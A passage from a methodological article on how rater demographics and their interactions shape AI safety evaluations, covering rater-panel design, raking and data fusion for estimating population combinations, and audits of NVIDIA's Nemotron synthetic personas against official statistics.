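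Some combined groups were more distinctive than groups defined by a single attribute. The researchers divided the agreement among members of a group by their agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 indicates a shared point of view. The ratio was 1.04 for Generation Z and 1.12 for Black raters, but about 1.4 for Black raters in Generation Z and 1.06 for Black raters in Generation X. No combination of age and gender stood out. This is better evidence that combinations matter than the DICES results, though the ratio doesn't test whether the separate effects of each attribute would add up to the same result. Agreement was also low to begin with, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so even the most cohesive groups disagreed a lot among themselves.

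Rastogi and colleagues then simulated ordinary evaluations with five raters per image. Panels that were all South Asian, all Latino or all Black tended to flag 24 to 28 images that five raters from outside the group would pass. That is about 6% of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, and the difference came from a single attribute.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) looked for the same kind of effect in eight datasets, including both of these. It sorted raters by country into cultural zones, using a map based on the World Values Survey. Adding cultural zones to age, gender and ethnicity improved the predictions in six datasets. Letting the effects of age, gender and ethnicity vary between zones improved them in only one.

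That dataset, D3, was also the largest and the only one whose creators had balanced age and gender within each zone. The other seven may have been too small or unbalanced to reveal an interaction. Their results are weak evidence that combinations of attributes don't matter, but they suggest that a team with an ordinary rater pool shouldn't expect to find such effects.

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated that about 10% of items would seem unsafe to raters from only one of four broad cultural groups. In D3, for instance, all five raters from one group flagged an angry comment about the Catholic Church, but none of the eight from another did. The 10% estimate is generous because it includes any item that was more likely than not to fit the description, sometimes based on three raters per group. Requiring a 70% probability lowers it to about 3%.

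### Most disagreement is within groups

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) examined ten sets of ratings for such things as toxicity, politeness and irony. Raters' recorded attributes explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in each set. By comparison, similar information explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted for president in 2012.

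Their calculation left out interactions, so it could have missed effects like those in the invented table of men and women above. But adding interactions to the DICES models raised the share explained by only about two percentage points. The DICES total of 28% is much higher, but it isn't comparable because it includes the round of data collection, which was associated with the largest differences in the study.

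Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether a language model could learn to predict individual ratings from the rater's age, gender, race and education. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on five datasets, including DICES-350. When they tested it on new texts rated by people from the training data, giving it those four attributes improved its predictions, but giving it the rater's identification number improved them much more. When they tested it on people whose ratings were not in the training data, the attributes made almost no difference.

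The attributes helped the model mostly with raters whose combination nobody else shared. For those people, a description such as "Hispanic woman, 40 to 44, college degree" identified a single person, and the model had learned that person's habits. For common combinations, where the model would have had to learn something about a group, the attributes gave little or no consistent gain. A report that breaks 104 raters into 30 small cells similarly risks mistaking the habits of individuals for those of groups.

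Still, none of this means that the group differences are false. Suppose two equally large groups of raters flag 30% and 40% of conversations on average, and that within each group the raters' own rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. The overall average is 35%, and each group's average is 5 points away from it. The variance splits into two parts:

- between groups: 5² = 25
- within groups: 20² = 400

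The groups account for 25 / 425, or about 6%, of the variance between raters. Saakyan and colleagues found a similar figure: demographics reduced the unexplained variance between raters by an average of 5% in their eight datasets. The groups would account for a smaller share of all variation in ratings, which Hu and Collier measured, because that total also includes differences between texts.

With 100 raters from each group, the gap of 10 points would be easy to detect, and its 95% interval would be about 4 to 16. But knowing someone's group would hardly help predict that person's rate, since the typical error would fall by only 3%, from 20.6 points to 20. Orlikowski and colleagues would have difficulty detecting such a small improvement, especially in DICES-350, where the model had to learn from fewer than 104 people. They also note that an earlier study by Fleisig and colleagues found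 the opposite, that demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse.

So both sides can be right, and a person choosing raters should consider a group's average but not assume that any one member shares it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), which compares the rules that different groups seem to follow, warns that such findings "cannot and should not be used to predict individual decisions".

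Groups with a small average gap can also differ widely on particular items. The 10-point average gap could come from a 10-point difference on every conversation, which would change the majority verdict only where opinion was already close to even. It could also come from complete disagreement on one conversation in ten and none on the rest. The lynching conversation fits the second pattern, since Black and white raters differed by 34 points on it, but the model without interactions showed no clear difference between them across all conversations.

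Some variation within groups is just inconsistency by individual raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each rater's judgements varied between items on the same theme. Most raters were more consistent than chance, but their consistency varied widely, and there was no clear line between good and bad raters. The ratings came from *PluriHarms* (2026), which collected harm judgements from Americans and found that predictions tailored to each person were more accurate than predictions based on consensus. A person's own answers evidently contain useful information that their demographic labels leave out.

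### More groups, more raters or better questions?

The table compares four designs for a team that can pay for 3,000 ratings. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, calculated here for an answer that truly divides raters evenly.

| Groups | Raters per answer | Answers covered | Standard error, all raters | Standard error, one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 600 | 22 points | not measured |
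| 6 | 30 (5 from each) | 100 | 9 points | 22 points |
| 6 | 150 (25 from each) | 20 | 4 points | 10 points |
| 30 | 150 (5 from each) | 20 | 4 points | 22 points |

Five raters per group are too few to show what a group thinks of one answer. Going from 6 groups to 30 at the same cost makes each group's result less than half as precise, though the overall result stays as precise as before.

Averages over many answers are easier to estimate, but they need enough different people. If raters in a group differ by a standard deviation of 20 points, an average from five of them will have a standard error of about 9 points, even if they rate thousands of answers. Twenty-four people would reduce the standard error to 4. Rastogi and colleagues had about that many in each of their 30 cells and asked each person to rate only about 50 images. Each image therefore got about one rating from each cell, which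 is enough to compare cells across the whole set but not to determine a cell's verdict on one image. Homan and colleagues also recommend having each person rate fewer items if that allows for more raters.

The best number of raters per item also depends on what the team wants to measure. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used real ratings to simulate two models, one of which had 30% of its responses changed at random. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell which model was worse. With DICES-350, most measures worked best with 40 to 100 raters per item. With a large set of social media comments, one rater per item was usually best for measures based on majority votes.

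For some measures, the best design for DICES-350 used only 1,000 ratings, 100 for each of ten conversations. That was enough because the simulation made the worse model worse at random across conversations, so almost any ten would reveal the difference. A real model may fail only on medical questions, or only in Spanish, and ten conversations could easily include no such cases.

Pandita and colleagues also found that evaluators overstate their certainty if they ignore that the same people rated many items. In one comparison with 5,000 ratings, accounting for this raised the p-value from 0.019 to 0.045. A team should therefore keep an anonymous identifier for each rater and store individual ratings as well as totals.

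Asking raters better questions may help more than dividing them into more demographic groups. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's moral values or past rating behaviour predicted safety ratings better than demographics did, though they note that this information is costly to collect at scale. *Who and What?* (2026) lists what several existing datasets record, including political ideology, media use, moral values and answers to questionnaires about the task. Experience can matter too. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that members of a group targeted by a remark often judge it differently from outsiders.

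Recording raters' attitudes doesn't always help. In Hu and Collier's comparison, the dataset whose recorded attributes explained the most, 10.6%, included attitudes and behaviour, but another that included attitudes reached only 4.5%. The questions probably have to be about what raters will judge. For a medical chatbot, a team might ask whether raters have a chronic illness or have ever received dangerous advice. Adding five such questions to a form that raters already fill in takes little effort. Recruiting equal numbers of people by their answers is much harder, so it makes sense to record attitudes for everyone and set recruitment targets only for the few groups that the team has a specific reason to compare. Giving all raters the same 20 or so answers to judge at the start also helps, because it shows how strict each person is.

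A team can save money by having a few people rate every answer in a first round and many more rate only the disputed answers in a second. The first round should include at least one rater from each group, because a random draw can miss a group. If everyone in one of four equally large groups would rate an answer unsafe and nobody else would, five randomly chosen raters will all pass it 24% of the time (0.75⁵). Including a rater from every group guarantees at least one unsafe vote, and the team can send any answer with an unsafe vote to the second round.

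## Recovering combinations when only marginals are published

When attributes interact, an evaluator needs to know how many people in the target population have each combination, but statistical offices and pollsters mostly publish one attribute at a time. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users live in rural areas and 40% have a degree. With these marginals, rural graduates could make up anywhere from 0% to 20% of users, so an evaluator who needs a single figure has to find more data or make an assumption. The table lists the options, starting with the best.

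| What the evaluator has | What to do | What the evaluator has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Microdata with both attributes | Count the people with each combination | The sample is sound and large enough |
| A published cross-table of the two | Read off the shares | The table covers the target population |
| Marginals and a smaller survey that asked about both | Adjust the survey's table to the marginals | The two attributes go together in the same way in the survey and the population |
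| Two surveys that each asked about one of them | Match people on the questions the surveys share | Nothing else connects the two attributes |
| Marginals only | Report the range, and multiply if a single figure is unavoidable | The attributes are unrelated |

The choice matters more when the interaction is larger. Multiplying the marginals gives an 8% share of rural graduates. If the true share is 4.8%, this error shifts the average failure rate by only 0.3 percentage points when the interaction is 10 points, but by 1.1 points with the medical chatbot's 35-point interaction.

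### Counting people directly

Microdata come first because they record the attributes together. The evaluator adds up the survey weights of everyone with the combination and divides by the total weight of the sample. (A respondent's weight is roughly the number of people that respondent stands for.)

USAFacts, an organisation that compiles government statistics, wanted to describe American families by income, family type and whether the head was 65 or over. Government tables didn't use those groupings consistently, so it made its own from individual records in the Current Population Survey (USAFacts, *Methodology Families & Individuals*, 2017).

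Even a large file has few people in rare cells. If 0.5% of people have a particular combination of traits, a file of 10,000 equally weighted records will contain about 50 of them, and the 95% interval for the share will run from about 0.36% to 0.64%. Pooling several years of data and merging categories that don't need to be separate both help.

The same records can supply the test population. *GTA* (Lämmer, Colley and Ebel, 2026) drew simulated Berlin travellers from a weighted national travel survey, so each one started with a real respondent's combination of attributes.

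### Using published cross-tables

A published table of residence by education gives the share of rural graduates directly. With three attributes, even the cross-tables for all three pairs may not determine how many people have all three.

The invented raters from the previous section show why. Young men and older women nearly all called an answer unsafe, while young women and older men nearly all called it safe. Cross-tables of age by gender, age by verdict and gender by verdict would each show 25% in every cell. Someone with only those tables would probably guess that 12.5% of all raters were young men who called the answer unsafe. The true figure is 22.5%, and any figure from 0% to 25% would fit the tables.

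*It does what it says on the tin* (2026) shows how easily a general quality check can miss the loss of a three-way pattern. It describes synthetic household records that reproduce two-way tables. Two versions scored 1.3 and 1.6 on a test of how well a statistical model could tell them from the real records, where 1.0 is the expected score if the model behind the synthetic data is correct. But in the real records, the ages of household heads depended on sex and marital status together, which two-way tables don't capture. The paper suggests adding three-way tables to the fit for anyone who needs that pattern.

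Published tables can be enough to build a synthetic population. In *Animarium*, Degli Esposti (2026) created 1.8 million synthetic residents of eleven Italian municipalities, with demographic attributes taken from census and register tables. Many joint distributions match those tables, and Degli Esposti used the one with *maximum entropy*, which spreads people as evenly as the tables allow. This is the same as assuming the attributes are independent when only marginals are available, but it keeps any associations contained in cross-tables and adds no others.

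A blank cell in a published table can mean that nobody has the combination or that the table doesn't cover it. Degli Esposti warns against confusing the two. If the census counted no widowed teenagers and the evaluator treats the blank as unknown, the model will generate large numbers of them. A blank for the education of children under nine may instead mean that the census didn't ask about it, and treating that blank as zero leaves the model with nowhere to place those children. The evaluator can tell which meaning applies only from the table's description of whom it covers.

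### Raking a small survey to the marginals

When nobody has published the cross-table, a small survey can show how the attributes combine, and the published marginals can correct the survey's totals. The usual method is *raking*, also called iterative proportional fitting. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published it in 1940, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Deming, W. Edwards*. Pollsters also use it to weight survey respondents.

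Suppose a survey of 600 users found 50 rural graduates, 100 rural non-graduates, 250 urban graduates and 200 urban non-graduates. It has too many graduates (50% instead of 40%) and too many rural people (25% instead of 20%). To estimate the numbers among 1,000 users, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Put the counts in a table with a row for each type of residence and a column for each level of education. This is the *seed*.
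2. Multiply each row by whatever brings it to its known total. The rural row has to go from 150 to 200 and the urban row from 450 to 800.
3. Do the same for the columns. After step 2, the table has 511 graduates, so the evaluator multiplies that column by 400/511. The other column goes from 489 to 600.
4. The columns are now right, but the rows have moved away from their totals. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both are close enough.

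| | Rural, degree | Rural, no degree | Urban, degree | Urban, no degree | All rural | All graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 50 | 100 | 250 | 200 | 150 | 300 |
| Round 1, rows | 66.7 | 133.3 | 444.4 | 355.6 | 200 | 511.1 |
| Round 1, columns | 52.2 | 163.6 | 347.8 | 436.4 | 215.8 | 400 |
| Round 2, rows | 48.4 | 151.6 | 354.8 | 445.2 | 200 | 403.2 |
| Round 2, columns | 48.0 | 152.5 | 352.0 | 447.5 | 200.4 | 400 |
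| Final | 47.9 | 152.1 | 352.1 | 447.9 | 200 | 400 |

The adjustment is nearly complete after two rounds, and the final share of rural graduates is 4.8%. The survey's share was 8.3%, much too high because the survey included too many rural people and too many graduates.

Raking keeps the seed's *odds ratio*. In the survey, the odds of having a degree were 50 to 100, or 0.5, for rural people and 250 to 200, or 1.25, for urban people. Dividing 0.5 by 1.25 gives an odds ratio of 0.4, where 1 would mean no association. Each raking step multiplies both entries in a row or column by the same number, which cancels out of the ratio, so the final table also has an odds ratio of 0.4.

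Of all the tables with the right totals, the raked one is also the closest to the seed in *relative entropy*:

relative entropy = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here q is a cell's share in the seed, p is its share in the new table, and the sum covers every cell. The sum is 0.033 for the raked table and 0.048 for the table that assumes independence. Naszodi (2023), in *The iterative proportional fitting algorithm and the NM-method*, proves that keeping the odds ratio is equivalent to minimising relative entropy for tables with two rows and two columns. Deming and Stephan had set out to minimise a chi-square measure, but *Contingency tables with prescribed marginals* shows that the two approaches agree in large samples.

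The accuracy of the estimate depends on the seed. With 600 respondents, sampling error alone gives the odds ratio a 95% interval of about 0.27 to 0.59, which puts the share of rural graduates between 3.7% and 6.1%. That range is still much narrower than the 0% to 20% the marginals allow, and it excludes the 8% that assuming independence would give.

Raking needs a seed table based on real data about how the traits combine. Marginals alone don't contain that information, although Lämmer and colleagues write that someone with only marginals can use raking to infer the joint distribution. If the evaluator starts with the same number in every cell, the first round gives 8% rural graduates and later rounds change nothing, which is the same result as assuming independence. An evaluator who has to rely on that assumption should say so: "We assumed that residence and education are unrelated, which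 gives 8% rural graduates. The published figures allow 0% to 20%."

### Empty cells and mismatched sources

A survey of 600 people has a 55% chance of missing a combination that one person in a thousand has. Raking can't add the missing combination, because it multiplies the survey's counts and zero times any number is zero. Researchers who build synthetic populations call this the *zero-cell problem*.

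An empty cell can also make the totals impossible to reach. Suppose 60% of another population is rural and 50% has a degree. At least 10% must then be rural graduates, so if the seed has none, raking never matches both totals. With the same empty cell but a population that is 50% rural and 50% graduates, the totals fit only if there are no urban non-graduates, so raking gradually empties that cell even though the survey found people in it. Fontana, Perrone and Rapallo (2025) work out which patterns of empty cells cause these problems when every marginal is evenly split, in *Zero patterns in multi-way binary contingency tables with uniform margins*.

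The evaluator can merge categories, combine several surveys or put a small number such as 0.5 in the empty cell. But some cells should stay empty. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2025) distinguishes *sampling zeros*, combinations the survey happened to miss, from *structural zeros*, combinations that are impossible. Adding 0.5 to every empty cell would fix the sampling zeros but also add impossible people, such as married six-year-olds, to the population.

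Combining marginals that cover different groups causes an error that is harder to notice. If the 20% rural figure covers all residents and the 40% with degrees covers adults over 25, raking will match both totals and produce a population that doesn't exist. When sources disagree, the evaluator can take the totals from one and the way traits combine from the other. For the city of Brescia, for example, Degli Esposti had a municipal register with 40,090 foreign residents and a census with 37,478. The register recorded which nationalities lived in which neighbourhoods, so Degli Esposti used it as the seed and took the totals from the census.

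The seed may also come from a different population. Suppose residence and education are unrelated within each of two age groups:

| | Rural | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 10% | 60% |
| 50 and over | 30% | 20% |

If the two groups are equally large, 20% of all people are rural and 40% have degrees, as in the main example. The overall odds ratio is 0.58, because older people are more often rural and less often graduates. If 80% of people were 50 or over and nothing changed within either group, it would be 0.71. An evaluator who borrows a seed from a population with a different age mix should therefore include age in the table and rake to the age totals too. Raking then keeps the odds ratio within each age group and allows the overall ratio to change.

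Old seeds have the same weakness. *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (Darsel, Côme and colleagues, 2026) compared a 1% sample of the Paris region's 2013 census, covering eight attributes per person, with each year's census up to 2021. By 2021, the sample's error on single attributes had grown tenfold, from a very low starting point, and its error on combinations of three attributes had tripled. Raking the old sample to each new year's totals for all eight attributes prevented most of the loss of accuracy. But few places publish projections for that many attributes, and raking to only the three with official projections (age, sex and department) helped much less.

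Raking to new marginals can't correct an association that has changed. Deming and Stephan warned that their method was "not by itself useful for prediction", and Naszodi argues that raking is suited to completing a table from a sample of the same population, but not to comparing populations. An evaluator who uses an American seed for Brazilian users assumes that the odds ratio is the same in both countries, but it may differ even if the association is equally strong by another measure.

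### Attributes that no survey asked about together

Sometimes one survey records age and residence, another records age and education, and none records all three. *Data fusion*, or statistical matching, combines the two surveys. For each person in the first survey, the analyst finds someone of similar age in the second and copies that person's education into the first person's record.

With the two age groups above, fusion gives 6% rural graduates in each group, and so 6% overall. That is better than 8% because it includes the part of the association that comes from age. But it misses anything else that connects residence and education, such as graduates moving to cities for work. If the true share is 4.8%, fusion has removed more than half of the error.

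The analyst has assumed *conditional independence*, that is, that people of the same age are equally likely to have a degree wherever they live. *Data Fusion for Joining Income and Consumption Information* (2020) credits Sims with first pointing this out in 1972. Neither survey can test the assumption, because neither contains both answers. Together, though, they narrow the possible range somewhat. Rural graduates could make up 0% to 10% of the younger group and 0% to 20% of the older group, so their overall share must be between 0% and 15%.

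Wu and Xiao (2026) used real answers from 3,360 Americans in 2019 to measure the error in estimates of how many had both credit-card debt and a car loan (*Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*).

| Method | Share with both debts |
|---|---|
| Marginals alone | 0% to 40.6% |
| Conditional independence, given whether people had investments | 21.2% |
| A commercial AI model's estimate | 16.1% |
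| The actual answers | 28.0% |

Assuming conditional independence undercounted the people with both debts by about a quarter. The AI model undercounted them by more, but it had less information because it was given only the share of people who had investments. One shared question is also very little to base a fusion on, and a richer set would probably have given a better estimate.

Assuming conditional independence is especially risky when looking for interactions. As Koo, Lim and Sohn (2026) point out, it implies that the copied attribute adds nothing to predictions once the shared attributes are known. Suppose a team copies people's trust in doctors from a health survey onto its chatbot users, matching them on age and sex. If the team then checks whether trust affects the failure rate among users of the same age and sex, it should expect to find no effect, even if one exists. *Statistical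 Matching via Schrödinger Bridge beyond Conditional Independence*, the paper by Koo and colleagues, proposes a method that allows for a connection beyond the shared attributes and reports better predictions on two real datasets. But two separate surveys can't show how strong that connection is, so the team has to assume its strength or estimate it from other data.

The best remedy is a small extra survey that asks about both attributes. Fosdick, De Yoreo and Reiter (2015), in *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information*, call such data "glue". In their example, the publisher HarperCollins had one survey of 4,001 people about how they discovered books and another of 5,015 people about which authors they read. To connect them, a polling company ran three-question surveys on popular websites and linked the answers of people who completed several. Those volunteers weren't a random sample,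 so the researchers used their responses only to estimate how the answers were related, not how common each answer was. A chatbot team could run a similar survey with three questions about age, residence and education, and use the result as a seed for raking.

A team that wants to copy many attitudes at once should take them all from the same person. Degli Esposti gave each synthetic Italian all 23 answers of one real survey respondent of similar age, sex and education, which preserves the correlations between answers. However, the survey has no information about places smaller than a region, so if trust in institutions appears lower in one neighbourhood, the difference can only come from the kinds of people who live there. Each respondent's answers were also given to dozens of synthetic people, so the uncertainty in the results is 2 to 20 times what one would calculate from the number of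 synthetic people.

### Bayesian networks

Transport planners simulate whole cities of travellers and need many attributes for each one. A *Bayesian network* lets them build a joint distribution from small pieces. It is a diagram in which arrows run from some attributes to others, with a table for each attribute showing how its values depend on the attributes that point to it. To create a person, a program might draw an age, then an education level given that age, and then a place of residence given both:

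P(age, degree, rural) = P(age) × P(degree | age) × P(rural | age, degree)

This formula is exact. Leaving out arrows simplifies it. Without the arrow from degree to residence, the last term becomes P(rural | age), and the network gives the same 6% rural graduates as the fusion did. Leaving out arrows also greatly reduces the data needed. Six yes/no attributes have 64 combinations, so a full joint distribution needs 63 separate numbers. If no attribute depends directly on more than two others, 19 are enough.

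The analyst has to decide which arrows to keep. Sun and Erath proposed these networks for synthetic populations in 2015. They used a program to compare possible diagrams and score how well each one fitted the data, according to *Scalable Population Synthesis with Deep Generative Modeling* (2018).

A network can produce people whose full combination of attributes never appeared in the sample. This helps with the zero-cell problem, but it also means the network can produce impossible people. It must be trained on microdata, so it is mainly useful when a sample exists but is too small for counting rare combinations directly.

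### Synthetic households

Epidemiologists also need to know who lives with whom, because infections spread within homes. They usually start with real households from census microdata, adjust how often each one appears until the totals for each neighbourhood match the published tables, and place the households on a map. Copying whole households preserves the combinations within them, such as the ages of parents and their children.

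*FRED (A Framework for Reconstructing Epidemic Dynamics)* describes an epidemic simulator built on such a population. The population covers the whole United States and is based on census microdata and tables for 2005 to 2009, with people assigned to schools and workplaces as well as homes. Most AI evaluations don't need this much detail, but a test of a voice assistant shared by a family might.

Descriptions of these populations sometimes overstate their accuracy. *Impact of demographic disparities in social distancing and vaccination on influenza epidemics* uses synthetic residents of Miami and a rural part of Virginia, and claims that a census of them would be "statistically indistinguishable from the original census". Raking guarantees a match only for the totals used in the fit. Any other combination depends on the seed and needs a separate check.

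### Checking against tables left out of the fit

A good check of a synthetic population uses data that was not used to build it. *Evaluation of Remotely Sensed Inundation Data Sets*, a study of flooding after Hurricane Harvey, used synthetic households that their makers had checked on variables left out of the raking. For combinations, the best test is a cross-table with more attributes than any table used in the fit. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Population Synthesis via Persistent Contrastive Divergence* (2026) fits 28 one-way and two-way tables covering 15 attributes, then tests the result on three three-way tables. The test is artificial, however, because the population behind these tables came from a simple Bayesian network, and real associations may be more complicated.

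*A synthetic population for agent-based modelling in Canada* notes that researchers don't agree on how to score such comparisons. One common score divides the typical error in a cell by the average cell's share:

standardised error = √(number of cells × sum of squared differences in share)

If the raked table is correct, an evaluator who assumes independence in the rural example gets each of the four cells wrong by 3.2 points. The average cell holds 25%, so the score is 3.2/25, or about 0.13.

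The score rises with the number of cells even when the population is accurate, because many cells contain few people. In *Masked Diffusion for Travel Diaries Synthesis* (2026), real households from one part of a survey scored between 0.14 and 0.74 against the 820 households in another part, depending on which attributes the researchers compared. A synthetic population with a score of 0.7 might therefore be excellent or poor. The evaluator should also score a second sample of real people and use that result as the standard.

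Darsel and colleagues could compare their populations with 90% of the region's census records, an unusually good standard. In the year the data came from, the plain 1% sample was closer to the truth on single attributes, pairs and triples than the populations from a Bayesian network or a *diffusion model*, a newer kind of generator that learns to turn random noise into realistic records. The Bayesian network was much better than the diffusion model on single attributes, but its lead on triples shrank in later years and sometimes disappeared. In the travel-diary study, a Bayesian network was the best of the learned generators at matching people to households, but not at matching travellers to trips.

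A chatbot team can run a small version of this check if it has a published table of, say, age by residence by education. It can first rake its seed to the three marginals alone and compare the result with the table. If the errors are no larger than a second real sample would produce, the team has some reason to trust the seed for unpublished combinations. Either way, it should then add the table to the fit and rake again, because those cells have already been counted and don't need to be estimated.

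## Generating synthetic personas and auditing their combinations

A synthetic population is a table of attributes. To use it in test conversations, a team has a language model turn each row into a description of a person and then write messages or answer questions as that person. The rows may combine attributes in the wrong proportions, and the model may write things that such a person wouldn't.

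### From official statistics to a written character

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a large collection of synthetic personas called Nemotron-Personas. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes how its software makes each one:

1. A program draws scores for five personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness, and attaches a short description to each score.
2. A *probabilistic graphical model*, from the family of methods that includes Bayesian networks, supplies an age, sex, education, occupation, marital status and place of residence. It relies on census tables and other official statistics.
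3. A language model reads the results and writes about the person's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies.
4. A language model then writes several short descriptions of the same person, for example as a worker, a patient, a traveller and a cook.

NVIDIA puts the total at about 53 million personas in seven countries, but it counts descriptions rather than people. For example, the Korean dataset's seven million personas describe one million fictional people, seven times each.

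The company trains its own models, also called Nemotron, on data made with these personas. In one method, one language model plays a user with a given persona while another plays an assistant that can use software tools, and their conversations become training examples. Personas also add variety to the requests that a model should learn to refuse. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) lists other uses, including evaluating AI agents for finance, healthcare and public services, and simulating the effects of policies. Some social scientists have personas answer surveys in place of people. This requires the right proportions of each kind of persona, whereas adding variety does not.

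### What the dataset cards disclose

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Korea-Extended*, the longer Korean edition, has a dataset card, a document that describes the dataset's contents and limits. The card states the assumption that sex, income, education and field of study each influence a person's detailed occupation independently of the others. Under this assumption, being a woman changes someone's chance of becoming an engineer in the same way whatever she studied.

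The card for the American edition, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA-Extended* (2025), assumes that occupation is independent of zip code among people of the same education, age and sex, which is the conditional independence described in the previous section. Under this assumption, commercial fishing would be as common in Kansas as on the coast of Maine among 40-year-old men with the same schooling.

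These warnings are useful but narrower than they may seem. Neither card describes a model that treats sex and occupation as unrelated. A model without interactions can still match the official tables of sex by occupation and field of study by occupation, but it can miss a three-way pattern, such as a gap between men and women that is wide among engineering graduates and narrow among nursing graduates. If either two-way table is wrong, the missing interactions can't be the only cause.

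### Cramér's V and the audit ratio

Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared the million Korean personas with official statistics. The main measure is *Cramér's V*, which puts the association between two attributes on a scale from 0, where they are unrelated, to 1, the strongest association the table allows:

V = √( Σ [(p − e)² / e] / (m − 1) )

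Here p is the share of people in a cell, e is the share the cell would have if the attributes were independent, and m is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. In the raked table of the previous section, 4.8% of users were rural graduates, compared with 8% under independence. Each of the four cells differs from independence by 3.2 percentage points, and V is about 0.16.

Bae divides the V measured among the personas by the V in the official statistics and flags the combination if the ratio is below 0.7. The data-fusion method in the previous section gave 6% rural graduates instead of 4.8%. Its personas would have a V of about 0.10 and a ratio of about 0.62, so this rule would flag the combination.

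The cut-off of 0.7 is a rule of thumb, as Bae acknowledges. The ratio also doesn't measure the direction of an association. If 11.2% of the personas were rural graduates, rural personas would be more likely than urban ones to have a degree, instead of less likely, and the ratio would still be 1.

### A million Korean personas

The basic attributes match official figures very well when checked individually. The share of women is within 0.1 percentage points, each province's share is off by 0.06 points on average, and ages are also close. Education is less accurate, with the share of people holding bachelor's degrees 7.1 points too high.

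The combinations vary much more. No suitable table existed for names or military service, so Bae constructed the official V from published rates or rules.

| Combination | V among personas | V in official data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 |
| Birth year, sex and first name | 0.205 | 0.183 | 1.12 |
| Sex, age and being in the labour force | 0.420 | 0.386 | 1.09 |
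| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 |
| Sex, age and active military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.36 |
| Field of study and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 |

A good ratio can hide large errors. Labour-force participation passes, but 61% of the male personas aged 19 to 29 are in the labour force, compared with 45% of real men that age. Among personas over 60, participation is about 13 points too low for both sexes.

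The personas' occupations are too evenly split between men and women. Women are 29% of machine operators among the personas but 10% in the official data, 25% of craft workers instead of 11%, and 40% of managers instead of 19%. In office work, where most actual workers are women, their share is 12 points too low. The missing interactions on the dataset card don't explain these errors in both directions. Bae can't tell whether the cause is a deliberate choice by NVIDIA, the settings of its sampling software or the language model.

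The flag for sex and occupation depends on how job titles are sorted. The personas have 2,120 different titles, while the official table has nine broad groups. The ratio of 0.58 came from a program that sorted the titles by simple rules. Bae then reviewed 757 titles by hand, moving building guards, for example, from service work to elementary work, and the ratio rose to between 0.71 and 0.73, just above the cut-off. The review wasn't blind, because Bae could see the program's suggestions. After the review, women still make up 29% of machine operators among the personas, and the association between sex and occupation is still clearly weaker than in the official data, so the flattening is a firmer finding than the flag.

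The shortage of soldiers among the personas doesn't depend on job titles. South Korea drafts young men, and Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are in service. The higher figure includes men doing social service instead of military duty. Only 1.1% of the male personas aged 19 to 25 are on active duty, a smaller share than the 1.7% of those aged 31 to 35. The different age ranges can't explain the gap between the personas and Bae's estimate. Even if no man aged 23 to 25 served, about 15% of men aged 19 to 25 would be in service, assuming that each birth year is the same size.

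Among the personas with education degrees, 40% have professional jobs, a group that includes teaching. In a 2018 survey of recent university graduates, the figure for education graduates was 83%. Some difference is expected because the personas cover all ages, but limiting them to four-year graduates aged 23 to 26 didn't reduce the gap.

First names were much more realistic, probably because NVIDIA had court records that listed names by birth year and sex together. Old-fashioned names are 56 times as common among personas born before 1950 as among those born between 1990 and 2007, in line with real naming fashions. When a source recorded attributes together, the personas had a good chance of reproducing the combination.

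Rare combinations need caution even where the overall association is right. About 89,000 records, or 9%, have a combination of sex, age band, province, education and occupation that appears fewer than five times, which is too few to estimate how many such people exist in Korea.

### The American personas and other countries

The American personas have a similar problem with sex and occupation. Bae compared women's share of ten occupations with the 2024 American Community Survey. In five of them, the personas' share was less than 0.8 times or more than 1.25 times the survey's figure. About half of the construction labourers were women, compared with about 4% in reality. Among customer service representatives, women's share was 26 percentage points too low. The assumption on the American card can't explain this either, because it is about where people live.

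The number of occupation groups outside that range varied from none of six in France to five of ten in the United States. Bae warns against ranking countries by these counts, partly because broad categories hide differences. Merging Korea's nine groups into six reduced its count from four to two. The comparisons outside Korea were meant to show that the method works elsewhere, and researchers from those countries still need to do full audits.

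### Sex, age and province together

A second audit of the same Korean dataset reached a much more favourable result because it looked at different attributes. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared the shares of people in 204 cells, made up of two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces. They used the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares:

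TVD = ½ × Σ |q − p|

Here p is a cell's share in the official data and q is its share among the personas. In the rural example, the raked table is 6.4 points away from the table that assumes independence, so the share of any group made up of these cells differs by at most 6.4 points between the two. Rural graduates and urban non-graduates taken together reach that limit, at 49.6% of users in the raked table and 56% under independence.

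Song and Hong calculated the distance for several official sources, before and after raking the personas to each source's totals for sex, age group and province.

| Official source | Distance before raking | Distance after raking |
|---|---|---|
| Population register, April 2026 | 1.81 points | 0.73 points |
| Population register, January 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.68 points |
| Population register, October 2024 | 0.83 points | 0.70 points |
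| Census of Korean nationals, November 2024 | 0.56 points | 0.54 points |

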